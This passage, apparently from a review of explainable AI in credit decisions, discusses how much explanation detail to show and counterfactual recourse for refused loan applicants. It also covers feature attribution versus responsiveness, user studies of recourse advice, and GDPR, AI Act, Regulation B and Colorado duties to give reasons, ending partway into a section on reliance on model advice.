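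A more direct test gave progressive disclosure only weak support. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) showed 32 people explanations of the data used to train an AI system, either summarized or detailed, with or without progressive disclosure. People who read detailed explanations gave higher ratings for trust, fairness and their own understanding. Participants preferred the detail even though it increased their cognitive load, the mental effort of using an explanation. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce that load, but it made people feel they had learned more.

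There may have been little overload to reduce. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, a workshop paper about the same study, Anik and Bunt (2026) reported an average load of 3.5 on a seven-point scale for detailed explanations. They also warned that people may feel they understand more than they do. The study's more objective measure was the accuracy of people's critiques of the system, but the critiques were hard to score because participants drew different and equally defensible conclusions from the same facts.

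The study's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), gives a more favourable account. According to the page, detailed explanations revealed in steps led to the best critiques and imposed no more load than the summaries, though people preferred the summaries. The claims about load and preference conflict with the published abstract, which deserves more weight. Also according to the page, each participant saw only one of the four versions, which would mean about eight people per version. Groups that small can't reliably show that detail helps more when revealed in steps.

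### Length and layout in language model explanations

A language model can write a long explanation as easily as a short one, and length can mislead people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A lender that tested letters of different lengths and kept the one readers found most convincing might simply choose the longest.

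Some long explanations are necessary, for example when a student has to check every step of a solution to a maths problem. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a better layout would help. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates, who each checked ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error. One group read ordinary text. The others used interactive versions of the same reasoning, laid out as separate blocks of text, lines of code or a diagram:

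| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The share of solutions judged correctly is a weak measure here. With nine wrong solutions out of ten, a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. Finding the faulty step is a better test, and all three interactive formats did significantly better on it than ordinary text. None was significantly faster. (The paper prints the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time. This is almost certainly a mistake, so the separate comparisons with ordinary text are better evidence.)

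The result suggests that designers should try a better layout before cutting content. It doesn't show that revealing steps one at a time helped, because the interactive formats also had colours, a summary of the problem and a two-panel layout. Only the code format didn't reveal steps one at a time, and students did about as well with it as with the interactive text.

### Whether experts want more detail

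These studies offer little support for giving laypeople a summary and specialists the full account. The music listeners had no technical training and understood the system best with the fullest explanation. In Springer and Whittaker's first study, people split evenly between more and less detail. The researchers suggest that personality traits, such as how much someone wants control or enjoys thinking hard, might matter, but they did not test this. Zhou and colleagues suspect that some students found the code format harder because they weren't used to reading code. If so, familiarity affected which format suited them, but not necessarily how much they wanted to see.

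None of these three studies compared experts with novices, so expertise may still matter. Letting people open further detail themselves at least saves the designer from guessing how much to show.

### A rule for choosing the amount

A reasonable rule is to show first whatever could change the user's action, and to keep everything else one step away. In practice:

1. Find the smallest set of true statements that lets the user choose between the available actions.
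2. Put anything unusual about the case before the explanation of the model. Where possible, have the user look at the case before seeing the model's answer.
3. If the result is too long, improve the layout and then leave things out. Tell the user that there is more.
4. Offer the remaining detail in layers, starting with what is most likely to matter to the decision.

Kulesza and colleagues give different advice for step 3. If users don't think a full explanation is worth their time, they suggest making it less sound but keeping it complete. This might be acceptable for song recommendations, where a wrong idea of the system does little harm. It is bad advice for a refusal letter, because the applicant may pay down the wrong debt.

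If the lender's model subtracts two points for every debt, the applicant's first layer could be one sentence saying she would reach the cut-off by clearing any two of her four open debts. The second could list the points for each input, and the third could describe the whole model. The loan officer's first layer would begin with the date of the records.

The rule combines results from separate studies, and none of them tested it as a whole. A designer should therefore watch for signs that the amount is wrong:

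| Signs of too much | Signs of too little |
|---|---|
| Users miss an odd case that people without the explanation notice | Users credit the model with abilities it lacks |
| Users study one complicated part and ignore the others | Users keep asking what else counted |
| Users predict the model less well after seeing more of it | Users stop believing a reason because it keeps recurring |
| Users take longer and decide no better | Users choose an action that fails because of something left out |

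False beliefs about the model are the least reliable of these signs. Every participant in the music study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs. One woman had read the list several times before she asked whether the system considered the lyrics. A line stating that the system ignores lyrics might have helped her, but more detail would not have.

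## Telling a person what they could change

To offer a refused applicant recourse, the lender has to look for a change that she could make and that would reverse its decision. That change may not involve the inputs that lowered her score most.

### From the nearest approval to the cheapest change

Wachter and colleagues gave counterfactual explanations three aims: to help people understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change next time. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, write Wachter and colleagues' search for the smallest sufficient change as

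c* = argmin_c [ loss(f(c), y′) + d(x, c) ],

where x is the applicant's data, c an altered version of it, f the model and y′ the decision she wants. The loss is large if the model still refuses c, and d measures how far c is from x. The usual distance scales each change by how much that input typically varies between people, so that one dollar and one debt don't count as equal steps.

Nothing in this formula stops c from describing someone she can't become, such as a person five years older. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restricted the search to changes she could make:

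minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x).

Here a is the set of changes, and A(x) contains only those possible for someone with her data. She can't change her age, her number of credit cards must be a whole number, and she can gain a PhD but not lose one. The cost function is zero if she changes nothing and grows with the size of the change.

Ustun and colleagues measure cost by how many other people a change would move her past. One version takes the largest such move in any input:

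cost(a; x) = max_j |Q_j(x_j + a_j) − Q_j(x_j)|,

where Q_j(v) is the share of people whose value for input j is at most v. A cost of 0.25 means that she has to move past a quarter of the population on at least one input. A second version, meant for choosing what to put in a letter, adds up the moves and charges more near the top of the scale. Going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income then costs over six times as much as going from the 50th to the 55th. Both versions treat equal moves in different inputs as equally hard unless an expert supplies other weights.

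For a model that adds up weighted inputs, their software either finds the easiest allowed change that would alter the decision or proves that none exists. The proof matters because an ordinary search that finds nothing may have missed a change that would work.

### Why the main reason can be the wrong advice

Suppose a lender uses this rule and approves anyone who scores at least 4:

score = income in $10,000s − 1.5 × open debts + 0.5 × years of credit history.

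The applicant earns $40,000 and has two debts and three years of history, so she scores 4 − 3 + 1.5 = 2.5. The average applicant earns $60,000, has one debt and eight years of history, and scores 8.5. Multiplying each difference between them by its weight gives her feature attributions:

| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Change that would be enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
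| Credit history | 3 years | 8 years | −2.5 | Wait three years |
| Income | $40,000 | $60,000 | −2 | Earn $15,000 more |
| Open debts | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | Close one debt |

The attributions add up to −6, the gap between the two scores. Credit history is the top reason, but she can only wait for it to grow. Debts are the smallest reason, yet closing one would bring her score to 4. If that moved her past 20% of borrowers and the pay rise moved her past 30%, closing a debt would be the smaller change, at 0.20 compared with 0.30, and the lender should recommend it.

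An attribution measures how far she is from some reference person, whereas recourse depends on how far she is from the cut-off and which steps she can take. The choice of reference person can also change the order of the reasons. If the reference were an approved applicant with an income of $50,000, no debts and four years of history, her attributions would be −0.5 for history, −1 for income and −3 for debts. Debts would then be the top reason, although neither she nor the model has changed.

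### How often true reasons offer no way out

US lenders, who must by law give refused applicants the main reasons, commonly pick the inputs with the largest attributions. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call the result "reasons without recourse" when changing the listed inputs wouldn't help. They propose ranking inputs by a responsiveness score instead:

responsiveness of input j = share of the reachable values of j that lead to approval.

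Suppose the applicant could close one or both debts within a year, or raise her income in steps of $5,000 up to $60,000. Closing one debt would be enough, and so would closing both, so debts score 1. Two of the four possible incomes, $55,000 and $60,000, would be enough, so income scores 0.5. Her history can grow by only one year, which isn't enough, so it scores 0. This ranking reverses the order of her attributions against the average applicant.

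Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public datasets about borrowers and listed up to four inputs for each person refused, the number that the US consumer finance regulator recommends. For the simplest type of model, logistic regression, they found:

| Dataset | One change is enough | Only several changes together work | No change works | SHAP lists with no input that works alone | The same after removing inputs nobody can change |
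|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 100% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 46.8% | 33.1% |

All percentages are shares of the people refused. The fourth column includes people for whom no single change would have worked, so any list would have failed this test for them. In the home equity data, they made up 59% of those refused, though some might still have benefited from a list that happened to name two inputs they could change together. SHAP named a sufficient single change for just over half of the other 41%. In the German data, it named no such change for anyone, even though nearly three quarters of those refused had one.

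Removing inputs that nobody can change, such as age, helped less than one might expect, because changing an input that can be changed may still not reverse the decision for a particular person, as with the applicant's credit history. The figures are also best-case, since Cheon and colleagues applied only limits that hold for everyone and left out personal ones, such as a duty to care for a child. They ran the tests on data and did not ask anyone to read the lists.

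Naming a responsive input isn't always enough. In another test, with a more complex model, one person who was using 99% of her available credit would have been approved if she had cut this to 66%, but not to 55%. Another, who earned $4,100 a month, could have got a loan by earning at least $581 less. Ustun and colleagues' software similarly gave a 28-year-old a list of changes that included making one more payment 60 to 89 days late. Such advice is faithful to the model, but a lender should treat it as a sign that the model needs fixing and not put it in a letter.

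The responsiveness score assumes that the reader picks a change at random, so it suits letters that name inputs without giving the size of the change. If a letter gives the exact change, one reachable value that works is enough, even if all the others fail.

### When one change brings others with it

A counterfactual holds every other input constant, but people's actions often change several at once. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) raised this objection to using counterfactuals as advice in *Algorithmic Recourse*. In Singh and colleagues' summary, the nearest counterfactual may not translate into the best set of actions, or even a feasible one.

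The advice in the loan example could fail, or it could ask for more than the applicant needs to do. Suppose the lender measures credit history from the oldest open account, and one of her debts is that account. If she closes it, her history drops from three years to one, she scores 4 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 3, and she is refused again. Closing the newer debt would have got her the loan. According to the table, she would need to earn $15,000 more, but a rise of $5,000 might let her pay off the newer debt as well. She would then score 4.5 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5, which is enough for approval.

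Karimi and colleagues would have the lender search for the cheapest action in a causal model, which describes how each input affects the others. In Cheon and colleagues' notation, an action v takes her to

x′ = x + v + z(v),

where z(v) is the knock-on effect on her other inputs. The difficulty is knowing z. Some effects are certain, since nobody can add a year to an account without getting a year older, and Cheon and colleagues include these. Whether a pay rise leads to fewer debts varies from person to person, and a lender's records of past applicants may not show it.

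*Towards Realistic Models of Change*, a 2026 thesis, distinguishes between the applicant's questions of what led to the refusal and how to improve the chances of approval. An accurate counterfactual answers the first without causal knowledge, but the answer to the second depends on what happens after she acts.

### When the model changes first

Ustun and colleagues define recourse for a fixed model, but lenders retrain their models. Suppose the applicant spends eight months paying off the newer debt, and meanwhile the lender switches to a retrained model that subtracts 2.5 points per debt instead of 1.5. With one debt left, she scores about 3 and the lender refuses her again, although she did what the letter advised.

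The advice can itself give the lender a reason to retrain its model. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute report that giving counterfactual explanations to many users can reduce a model's accuracy. For example, if thousands of applicants close a debt just before reapplying but are no more likely to repay, the number of debts will predict repayment less accurately.

One remedy is to recommend more than the minimum change. If the applicant closed both debts, she would score at least 5.5 under either version of the model. Ustun and colleagues suggest a similar margin for a different problem, in which people unknowingly change an input that the letter doesn't mention. A margin makes the advice safer but harder to follow. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) is part of a line of research on making recourse last. The lender could also promise to judge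 her by the old rule for a year. This would require no new algorithm but might cause the lender some extra losses.

### What people say they prefer

Most studies of recourse ask people for their opinions. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) explains that doing more is difficult because researchers would have to create a realistic situation in which someone feels a machine has treated them unfairly in a matter that affects their life.

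Kirfel and Liefgreen concluded in a 2021 workshop paper that actionability shapes how people perceive counterfactual explanations. A later study points out, however, that they did not base the suggested changes on their participants' own data. Studies reviewed in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) generally found that people consider counterfactuals more actionable than lists of important inputs, especially after a refusal. But a counterfactual that ignores a person's needs may be worse than a list.

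Singh and colleagues tested whether people want instructions as well as a target. They asked 54 online participants to rank three explanations for each of 15 lending cases. One explanation gave only the target, such as an income above $42,000. Another added a general direction, such as reducing total debt, and the third named a specific action, such as paying off a car loan. The specific action came first in about 50% of the 810 rankings, the general direction in 26% and the target alone in 24%. The reasons participants gave show that their choice also depended on whether they thought the action was feasible and socially appropriate.

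These participants played loan officers choosing what to tell a customer, so the study doesn't show what refused applicants want. In six of the 15 cases the model had approved the loan, so there was no refusal to reverse. The result still points to a gap in counterfactuals, because "earn $15,000 more" states the change an applicant needs but not how to make it. Singh and colleagues suggest finding the steps with planning software that considers how burdensome each action is and how likely it is to succeed, but they wrote the study's explanations by hand.

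A target can also be a range instead of a single value. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested both on 252 online participants who played loan applicants. Each person saw either single values or ranges, presented as numbers, sentences or pictures, and answered 12 questions that tested their understanding. Ranges improved participants' scores, sense of understanding and confidence. The style of presentation affected how long they took but not how well they understood.

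Ranges contain more information than single values, so some of this advantage is unsurprising. Someone told only that an income of $55,000 would be enough can't be sure whether $58,000 would be too, whereas a range would tell them. The study measured comprehension, which people need before they can act on advice, but not whether they could or would follow it.

### Whether the formal cost matches what people accept

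Recourse methods assume that people prefer smaller changes. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima tested this assumption in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) with 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted 16 facts about themselves and, two weeks later, were told that an AI system had refused their imaginary application. Each received five plans for getting approval and rated on a seven-point scale how reasonable each plan was as an explanation and how willing they were to carry it out.

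The researchers analysed 1,738 ratings, after dropping 72 for plans that included a change the participant considered impossible. They measured a plan's size by the number of changes and by their total distance, and neither measure was related to how reasonable people found the plan as an explanation. People were most willing to act on the smallest plans. Their willingness fell as plans grew, then levelled off. Making a large plan somewhat smaller may therefore not persuade anyone to follow it.

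The first result is weaker than it looks, because the plans had little to do with why the loans were refused. A hidden rule rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, and everyone had asked for a third. The researchers made each plan by listing the differences between the participant's profile and that of someone who earned a third more. One participant was advised to telework slightly more, answered "Almost same" and gave the plan the lowest rating, which seems sensible given that the change was irrelevant. People might find small changes more reasonable if those changes affected the decision.

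Individual limits probably matter more than a general distance. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports that people's choices closely matched a distance that weighted the inputs by each person's priorities. Participants also had firm limits. One ruled out any income rise above 20% because it would mean changing jobs. By that standard, the loan applicant's alternative of earning $15,000 more, a 37.5% rise, isn't recourse. A lender could ask applicants for such limits and add them to A(x). One study covered by *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* found that people benefited more from setting limits like these than from ranking inputs by priority.

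People's view of the refusal also affects their view of the plan. In another car-loan scenario with 534 participants, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima found that those who rejected the decision before seeing a plan later rated the plan as less reasonable and less feasible. Some changed their minds when they felt the plan explained the lender's criteria or was realistic.

Researchers have also started to use AI models in place of human participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) adapted the first car-loan study, using 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants from the German credit data. GPT-5 mini gave higher willingness ratings to plans with smaller changes (the rank correlation between closeness and willingness was 0.50). This resembles the assumption built into the algorithms, but the human ratings deserve more weight because a language model has no job or debts of its own.

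*An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) offers a questionnaire for rating how actionable an explanation is. Its ratings agreed with the choices of separate participants who compared explanations in pairs. The questionnaire is therefore useful for comparing drafts of a letter, though both it and the paired comparisons measure people's opinions.

### What people chose when they had to act

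*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) came closer to observing action. Participants played career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. They saw a student's level in four skills and an explanation of the rejection, then chose up to four courses over three semesters. The student had to get the internship on the second attempt, and as soon as possible because money was short. Participants earned a bonus for each success, and a larger one if it came sooner.

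In the first experiment, with 100 people in the analysis, the explanation was either a counterfactual or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The algorithm that generated the explanations had no information about the course timetable. The recommended courses fitted into two semesters in some tasks but took three in others, where a different choice would have taken two.

| Outcome | Counterfactual | Ranked list of skills |
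|---|---|---|
| Successful second applications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed when the advice fitted the timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed when it did not | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Share of participants who preferred it | 74% | 26% |

The difference in success was not statistically significant, but both differences in time were. Most people followed the counterfactual closely, even when it meant the student lost a semester. With the ranked list, they more often weighed the skills against the timetable. They still preferred the counterfactual by almost three to one, so a lender that asked customers which letter they preferred could pick the one that serves some of them worse.

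Two further experiments tested possible improvements on the ranked list. Adding the size of each skill's importance made no significant difference. Showing two counterfactuals instead of one led to more successes than the list, but students still lost time when the advice clashed with the timetable.

This seems to contradict Cheon and colleagues' finding that lists of important inputs often mislead, but every skill in the internship task was one that a student could improve by taking a course. The student could therefore act on any reason listed, whereas a loan applicant's list may have credit history at the top. The timetable was also designed to make the counterfactual fail. Upadhyay and colleagues present the result as proof that such cases exist, and it doesn't show how common they are.

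The participants chose courses for imaginary students, with a few cents at stake. None of these studies followed people who had really been refused something to see whether they made the suggested change and then succeeded. Even the cost formulas have had little testing. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had seriously benchmarked them before.

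### Who should have to change

Recourse requires the applicant to adapt to the lender's rule. If the rule is unfair, the advice leaves the work of correcting it to the person the rule harms, and may make the refusal look like her own failing. Upadhyay and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation, which includes appeals and demands to change or abolish the algorithm. They note that research on recourse assumes the applicant is the one who must change.

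In an unintended example from the first car-loan study, participants could have satisfied the hidden rule by borrowing a quarter of their income instead of a third, but none of the plans mentioned the size of the loan. Some plans called for earning a doctorate or becoming president of a company. One participant, whose plan listed ten changes, found it fairly acceptable "Because I realize how much I'm not enough". The plan led this person to accept a refusal without learning the rule behind it.

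Defenders of recourse can reply that calculating it for a whole population exposes unfair rules. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35, then set both to approve the same share of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse, a measure of how hard it is to change the decision, was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. In another dataset, they traced a lack of recourse to an input that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. A lender could replace it with one that records only recent defaults, so that an old default would eventually stop counting against the applicant. They also found models of nearly equal accuracy that differed in whether they gave everyone recourse, so a lender can sometimes provide it with little loss of accuracy.

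This reply works well for auditors, who can compare groups and demand a different model. It helps the applicant less, because she sees only her own letter. A list chosen only for responsiveness would leave out her credit history, because she can't change it soon enough. She would not learn that it lowered her score the most, which she might need to know to argue that the rule penalises young people. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that the actions their method finds do not reflect the main reasons for a decision.

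The letter should therefore give her both. It could say that her short credit history counted most against her and that closing her newer debt would be enough for approval, and explain how to correct an error or appeal. She may need the loan long before any complaint succeeds, and she should keep the right to complain if she follows the advice. If no change would reverse the refusal, Cheon and colleagues suggest that the lender withhold the explanation and notify the model's developers or a regulator. Notifying them is sensible, but the lender should also tell the applicant that nothing she can change would help, so that she doesn't spend months trying.

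## How specific the law requires reasons to be

The European Union and the United States both require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and both reject some reasons as too vague. The rules are meant to let the applicant do up to three things: contest the decision, correct wrong information, or improve her chances next time. To contest the decision, she needs its true main reason, even if that is something she can't change. To correct an error, she needs to see the records the lender used. To improve her chances, she needs to know what she could change to get approved.

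### Meaningful information in the European Union

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase requires.

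An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this information was inadequate. An expert appointed by another Austrian court then asked for CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, the ranges of data that received the same value, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the result.

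The Court of Justice took a position between these extremes. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can give their point of view and contest the decision. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and intelligibly, so that the person understands which of her data the system used. The Court considered three ways of doing this:

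- **Handing over a formula:** A complex formula is not enough on its own.
- **Describing every step:** This isn't enough either, because it is not concise or intelligible.
- **Describing the effect of different data:** A national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result.

The last option is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The Court did not require it, and a single counterfactual might not be enough. If the lender tells the refused applicant only that she would have got the loan with one fewer debt, she doesn't learn that the lender also used her income and credit history.

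A lender can't avoid the duty by saying its model is complicated. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant also has a separate right to see her personal data and check that it is correct.

In the loan example, an officer can overrule the score, so the lender might argue that the decision isn't solely automated. The blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes two obstacles to this argument. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The second obstacle is the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. If the assessment involves automated processing at all, the directive entitles the applicant to a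 clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and to a review of the decision.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that evaluate creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Under *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (European Union, 2024), she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. For the loan applicant, the explanation should include how much the score counted and whether an officer considered making an exception.

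It is not entirely clear when this right, set out in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, begins to apply. An amendment now in force, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, left the Act's general starting date at 2 August 2026 and postponed only certain obligations, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The amended *Article 113* moves three sections on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes credit scoring. Article 86 is not in those sections, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, those sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027 and that the right does not cover any credit model before then. Until a court settles this, an applicant is safer relying on the GDPR or the credit directive.

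### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out what lenders must do to comply. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons and indicate the principal ones. It cannot just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, officially interprets this duty in its *Comment for 1002.9*. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons but says, without citing evidence, that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. For example, if "age of automobile" was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant can't see what her car has to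 do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The interpretation also suggests two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. The choice can change the letter completely. Under the scoring rule used earlier to work out her recourse, the refused applicant, who earns $40,000 and has two debts and three years of history, fell 1.5 points short of approval. Suppose that people who just pass typically earn $45,000 and have one debt and two years of history:

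| Factor | Points against the average applicant | Points against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Income | −2 | −0.5 |
| Open debts | −1.5 | −1.5 |

One letter would start with her credit history, which she can only wait to improve. The other would start with her debts and wouldn't mention her history. Both methods comply with Regulation B. The comparison with people who just passed will probably be more useful to her, because those differences add up to the 1.5 points she was missing.

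Lenders can use the sample notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, which include a checklist of common reasons, but they may not tick the closest reason if it is inaccurate. A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The lender in the example could not tick "excessive obligations in relation to income", because its model counts debts without comparing them to income, so it would have to write its own reason under "other".

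A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants correct mistakes. If the lender used a credit report, it must tell the applicant which agency supplied the report and that she can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. The lender must still give its reasons for the refusal, because they may include things that are not part of her credit score.

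### Whether the guidance on complex models still stands

The CFPB issued two circulars that applied these rules to machine learning. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. Some lenders generate reasons from an approximation of the model. The circular required them to be able to check that the approximation was accurate, and said this might be impossible for some models.

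*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (CFPB, 2023) addresses reasons that are true but too broad. Under the circular, if a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would likely not be specific enough, even if the lender believes that profession predicts income. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either. The lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

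The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents covered by the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), in which the agency did not dispute their content but said its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance. America's Credit Unions reported in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* that the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

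The circulars created no legal duties of their own, so their withdrawal removed none. The Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation still require specific and accurate reasons, and the rule against ticking the closest listed reason is in the regulation's appendix. But lenders no longer have the circulars' worked examples, and a lender that cites only "purchasing history" can now argue more easily that this is specific enough.

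Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (NCLC), from the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, describes three major changes. None affects the duty to give reasons, but one affects what applicants can do with them. The CFPB now takes the view that the Act doesn't prohibit neutral practices just because they harm a protected group more. A young applicant who learns that her short credit history counted most against her would therefore find it harder to base an age discrimination claim on it.

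From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's Department of Law has already adopted rules under the law, and these rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

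### One refusal under each law

The duties differ in what they ask lenders to describe, how much of it, and why:

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Unit | Amount | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | In force | Personal data and how the system used them | Enough to understand the decision, but not every step | Contest |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Appears to apply, but open to dispute | The AI system's role and the elements of the decision | The main elements | Not stated in the article, presumably contest |
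| Regulation B | In force | A factor the lender considered | The principal reasons, usually no more than four | Improve, correct, and detect discrimination |
| Colorado's AI law | Starts on 1 January 2027 | An item of data | All the data AI used | Correct |

The lender could send the applicant any of four short letters. The verdicts below are readings of the rules, since no court has ruled on these letters:

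| What the letter tells her | Regulation B | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Her score was too low | Fails | Fails |
| "Length of credit history, income, number of open debts" | Passes | Probably fails, because it doesn't explain how the lender used the data |
| The whole scoring formula and her data | Doubtful, because it doesn't pick out the principal reasons | May pass, because this formula is short and the Court's objection was to complex ones |
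| One fewer debt would have been enough | Fails if the lender's method makes credit history a principal reason | May pass, but omits the other data used |

None of the four would satisfy Article 86, because none explains what part the scoring system or the loan officer played. A letter could meet all three duties in a few sentences by describing the process, listing the principal reasons in order, and stating what change would have led to approval.

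A lender that chooses reasons only by responsiveness also risks violating Regulation B, because if it compares her with the average applicant, it must disclose her credit history as a principal reason.

None of the duties requires recourse. A US lender could comply by listing only factors the applicant can't change. In the EU, a lender could tell her that three more years of credit history would have been enough, which explains the effect of different data as well as a statement about her debts would. Article 86 requires the main elements of the decision, whether or not she can change them, and Colorado's law will help only if the data are wrong. Omitting recourse is reasonable in rules meant to help people contest decisions, but it is a weakness in Regulation B, since the CFPB named improving one's credit as a purpose of the notices. An applicant given a reason such as "number of accounts"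 can't tell whether she has too many or too few.

### Whether such reasons help their readers

Cheon and colleagues' tests suggest that lawful reasons often give people nothing to act on. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the SHAP method they tested is very similar to comparing an applicant with the average, a comparison that Regulation B allows. Upadhyay and colleagues' internship experiment had more favourable results for ranked lists, but it covered only lists on which every item could be changed. Neither study tested real refusal notices on the people who received them.

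SmarterArticles also describes several 2026 papers that question whether current methods can satisfy European law. In one, a legal scholar in Poland calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". In another, three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular methods can't reveal whether a decision was wrong. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to prove she would have repaid the loan. It matters less if she wants to show that the lender counted a debt she had already paid off, because a faithful explanation and her own records would be enough.

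Testing notices only on their readers would also miss one of their intended benefits. US courts have reasoned that lenders will be less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain their decisions. If so, the duty to give reasons could protect applicants who never read the notice, and researchers would have to look for that effect in lenders' decisions.

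## Helping a person decide whether to follow a model's advice

A loan officer needs an explanation before deciding whether to overrule the model's score, whereas a refusal letter explains a decision already made. The officer can go wrong by overruling an accurate score or by following an inaccurate one, and an explanation that prevents one mistake can easily cause more of the other.

### Why more agreement isn't better judgement

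Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review how researchers measure appropriate reliance. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They distinguish reliance, which is what people do, from trust, which is how people feel about a system. For example, an officer may distrust the score but still have to use it.

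Suppose the officer handles 100 applications, and the model's advice is right on 75 of them:

| Model's advice | What the officer does | Result | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Correct decision | 60 | 65 |
| Right | Overrides it | Under-reliance | 15 | 10 |
| Wrong | Follows it | Over-reliance | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong | Overrides it | Correct decision | 15 | 10 |

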